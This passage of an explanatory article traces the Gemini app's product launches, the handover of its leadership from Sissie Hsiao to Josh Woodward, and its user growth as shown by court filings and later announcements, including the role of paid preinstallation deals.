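Deep Research, which Citron announced on 11 December, is a better example of what a product team can build around a model. A subscriber asks a question, and Gemini proposes a research plan for the subscriber to revise or approve. Gemini then searches the web, using what it finds to choose its next searches, and after a few minutes produces a report with links to its sources. At launch, Deep Research ran on 1.5 Pro, which subscribers had been using since May. It also relied on Google's experience in finding information on the web, the speciality of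 the division that Hsiao's team had just left. In March 2025 Google switched it to the newer Flash Thinking model and let people try it for free.

As part of the launch of Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones in January 2025, Hsiao announced on Google's blog that people could add images, files and videos to a Live conversation. Gemini also replaced Samsung's Bixby as the default assistant on these phones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung debuts new Galaxy S25 smartphone series with Google’s Gemini AI assistant* (2025).

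The clearest benefit of sharing a lab came in March 2025. Li (2025), in *Google ‘Astra’ ready to launch as it joins the main Gemini team*, reported that the product team for Project Astra was joining Hsiao's team. Astra was Google DeepMind's attempt at a general assistant that could see and discuss the world around it, and the source of the live video that Hsiao had promised for 2024. Some of its researchers stayed in the lab's research arm. The two teams had already been working closely, so the transfer mostly formalised an existing partnership, but it was simpler to make within one organisation than between two.

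On the same day, Chris Struhar became vice president of product for the Gemini app, reporting to Hsiao. He had worked on Facebook from 2010 until he left Meta at the end of 2023, and Google praised his record of getting products released. Hsiao remained in charge of the app for less than a month after his appointment.

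## The change of leader in April 2025 and the app's growth before and after

Hsiao stepped down as head of the Gemini app on 2 April 2025. Josh Woodward replaced her while continuing to lead Google Labs, the company's group for experimental AI products. Albergotti first reported the change, based on memos to staff, and a Google spokesperson confirmed it to Reuters, as Singh and Cai reported in *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down*.

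### The memos

Hassabis told staff that the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". Hsiao called her time in charge "chapter 1" of the Bard story and wrote that she was optimistic about handing over to Woodward for "chapter 2". Google staff still called the group the "Bard team" more than a year after the chatbot was renamed Gemini. Hsiao planned to take a "short break" and then return to Google in a new role, which the company did not specify.

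It is not clear whose decision this was. Albergotti, citing the memos, wrote that Google was "replacing" Hsiao, and Singh and Cai used the same word in reporting what the company had told staff. Neither article quoted Google on who made the decision, and Hsiao, Woodward and Hassabis declined to comment to Albergotti. Hassabis was Hsiao's direct superior and gave the reason for the change, so he must at least have approved it. He may have asked her to go, or she may have wanted to move on after more than two years of trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Her immediate exit, with no next job announced, looks a little more like Google's choice than hers, but a planned handover could have looked the same from outside.

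### Why Woodward

Woodward's main success was NotebookLM, which Google Labs had launched under him. NotebookLM can turn long documents uploaded by a user into something like a podcast, in which two AI-generated hosts discuss the contents. His team had also built Project Mariner, an AI agent that controls the Chrome browser to navigate the web and fill in forms, but Google had not yet released it to all users.

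Albergotti thought Hassabis wanted someone who could turn the lab's research into easy-to-use products. He thought models had become good enough to be more than a novelty, so the software built around them now mattered as much as the models themselves. He pointed to Cursor, which sells AI tools to programmers, and Harvey, which sells them to lawyers. He considered Hsiao a good choice for the earlier period, when a large, deliberate company had to start behaving like a startup and her long service helped connect the two cultures. He argued that Google should now try many more ideas like NotebookLM and Mariner.

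His main example came from the week before the handover. Google had released Gemini 2.5, which took first place in Chatbot Arena, but OpenAI's new image generator got more attention. The example is imperfect because an image generator also needs a strong model. NotebookLM is a better example, since it became popular by putting models that Google already had to a new use.

The argument explains why Google might choose Woodward, but it does not show that Hsiao had neglected products. Her team had released Deep Research less than four months earlier.

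### How many people used the app Hsiao left

The best figures for the end of Hsiao's tenure come from a court case. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The hearing on remedies ran from 22 April to 9 May 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), and Hsiao was a witness. The Justice Department wanted to stop Google from extending its power in search to AI.

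According to Schoon's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*, a slide shown at the hearing put the Gemini app at 350 million monthly and 35 million daily users in March 2025. The figures for October 2024 were 90 million and 9 million. Both nearly quadrupled in five months, an average growth of about 31 percent a month.

In both months, 10 percent of monthly users opened Gemini on a given day, so the average monthly user opened it on about three days out of 30. TipRanks, an investor site, gave estimates for ChatGPT of 160 million daily and 600 million monthly users. That is 27 percent, or about eight days out of 30. These estimates are rougher than Google's figures for its own app, and Digital Watch's *Google’s Gemini AI sees rapid surge in adoption* attributed the daily number only to "some sources".

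*United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the ruling on remedies, gives Google's estimates of how many queries each chatbot handled a day as of 28 March. The table shows them beside the user figures. Meta AI is Meta's assistant in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and its monthly figure is from January.

| Chatbot | Monthly users | Daily users | Queries a day | Queries a day per monthly user |
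|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 600 million | 160 million | 1.2 billion | 2.0 |
| Gemini | 350 million | 35 million | 140 million | 0.4 |
| Meta AI | 700 million | Not given | Over 200 million | 0.3 |

Gemini had more than half as many monthly users as ChatGPT, but only about a fifth as many daily users and about an eighth as many queries. Hsiao's team had persuaded many people to try the app, but far fewer to rely on it. Google had a reason to stress this gap in court, because the judge would have less cause to restrict a chatbot that was far behind its rivals. But OpenAI also calculated a large gap, with ChatGPT holding about 85 percent of the American market in December 2024 and Gemini 7 percent.

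Schoon was unsure whether Google's count included people who used Gemini inside Gmail or Google's office software. Hsiao's testimony suggests the October figures excluded them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), she defined a unique user as someone who had logged in to a Google account through the Gemini app. By the time of the hearing, people could use the app without signing in. If Google counted those visitors in March, part of the growth came from a broader definition of a user.

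Hsiao also testified about how many subscribers Gemini Advanced had and what share of them were paying rather than on a free trial, but the public version of the filing redacts both figures.

### From 350 million to a billion

Google has since announced new totals every few months, though it has said less about daily use. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the Wall Street Journal's figures for July and October 2025. The May 2026 figure comes from *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and the July 2026 figure comes from IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). The app had passed a billion monthly users by 11 August, when Google published *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

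| Date | Monthly users | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | |
| March 2025 | 350 million | 52 million |
| *Woodward takes over, 2 April 2025* | | |
| July 2025 | 450 million | 25 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million | 67 million |
| May 2026 | 900 million | 36 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million | 25 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Too close to July's figure to compare |

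The app grew fastest in percentage terms during Hsiao's last months, when it was still small. It added the most users per month in the summer and autumn of 2025, under Woodward. The monthly gain roughly halved just after the handover, but this isn't evidence about his leadership, because a new manager can't have changed much by July.

Gemini's users also began to come back more often. Daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, according to IANS, while monthly users slightly more than doubled, so the share of monthly users who came on a given day must have risen by about 40 percent. If that share was still 10 percent in July 2025, it would have been about 14 percent a year later, roughly half the spring 2025 estimate for ChatGPT.

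The Philadelphia Inquirer described Gemini's 900 million users as on a par with OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT. This comparison probably overstates Gemini's popularity relative to ChatGPT's, because Google counts monthly users while OpenAI usually counts weekly users, of whom it reported more than 400 million in spring 2025. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals.

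### What brought the users

Google put Gemini where people would come across it without looking for it. A phone maker installs the app before selling the phone and makes it the default assistant. Google was also replacing Assistant with Gemini on phones people already owned. Internal documents cited by the Justice Department show that the company decided in April 2024 to "lean into Gemini as the default assistant". By October it had estimated how many millions of users the replacement could add, but that number is also missing from the public filing.

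Google paid for some of this placement. A three-year agreement with Samsung took effect on 1 January 2025, in the middle of the app's fastest growth. Samsung earned money only on phones that came with Gemini installed and set as the default, and part of its monthly payment depended on how much people used the app. In a September 2024 presentation, Google put the operating loss on a Samsung deal at $2.8 billion over three years. Google would be unlikely to accept such a loss unless it expected placement to bring in many users. These details came from Google's own documents and executives, although the Justice Department chose them to support its case against the company. Hsiao testified that Gemini was preinstalled on Samsung's phones in the United States.

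Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributed most of the adoption to installation on Android phones. Google's figures from August 2026 fit that view, with over 100 million active users on Apple's iOS, about a tenth of the total. iPhone owners have to choose to download Gemini, so their numbers are a fair guide to how the app does without being preinstalled. Still, 100 million is a lot of people, and some of the other 900 million would surely have sought Gemini out too.

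Placement doesn't guarantee regular use, as Meta AI's low number of queries per user suggests. But the share of Gemini's monthly users who came daily held at 10 percent between October 2024 and March 2025. It should have fallen if the app's growth under Hsiao had come only from people opening it once by accident.

The app's user growth is harder to attribute to better models. When Gemini 2.5 topped the model rankings in March 2025, the app was handling about an eighth as many queries as ChatGPT, and over the next four months it gained users more slowly than before. Most people don't follow these rankings. A better model may do more to keep users than to attract them. That would fit the later rise in daily use, although the rise could have other causes.

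Image generation may have helped more. The Wall Street Journal article that Willison quoted, which reported the rise from 450 million to 650 million users, also covered Nano Banana, Google's popular image tool, but the passage he quoted does not attribute the growth to the tool. By August 2026, though, the app was generating more than 150 million images a day, whereas in March 2025 it had handled only about 140 million queries of all kinds a day. Google said small businesses were using the app to make marketing material. Pichai credited newer features such as Daily Brief and Gemini Spark, a personal assistant, when he announced the July 2026 figure.

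Placement was probably the largest cause of the app's growth, both before and after the handover, because it reached the most people and Google was willing to pay heavily for it. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, similarly told the New York Times that a model's quality matters, but so does how easily people can find it. Hsiao's team still had to build an app that people would keep using.

Mehta's ruling of September 2025 let Google keep paying for placement but banned exclusive deals for the Gemini app. Google could no longer require phone makers to take Gemini in order to get the Play Store, Android's main app shop, and it had to let them offer rival chatbots. The app's monthly user total still grew by more than half between October 2025 and August 2026, though it might have grown faster without these limits.

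### Who has led the app since

The management above the app changed again in August 2026. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. On the same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, was leaving to found a startup with three colleagues. The company said the two moves were unconnected.

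Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* described a lab under pressure, with its Gemini 3.5 Pro model months late and several leading researchers lost to competitors. Google did not link the leadership change to any delay. Most of the problems Axios listed involved models and staff, while the app had just passed a billion users. Some employees also saw Kavukcuoglu's lesser title as a sign that the lab was losing influence within Google.

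Axios did not mention a change in leadership at the app itself. Woodward may well still run it, but there is no clear public confirmation of who held the job in late 2026.

Google said Hsiao would return from her break to a new job, but there is no public record of whether she did or what the job was. Court papers from spring 2025, a few weeks after she stopped leading the app, still list her as a Google witness.
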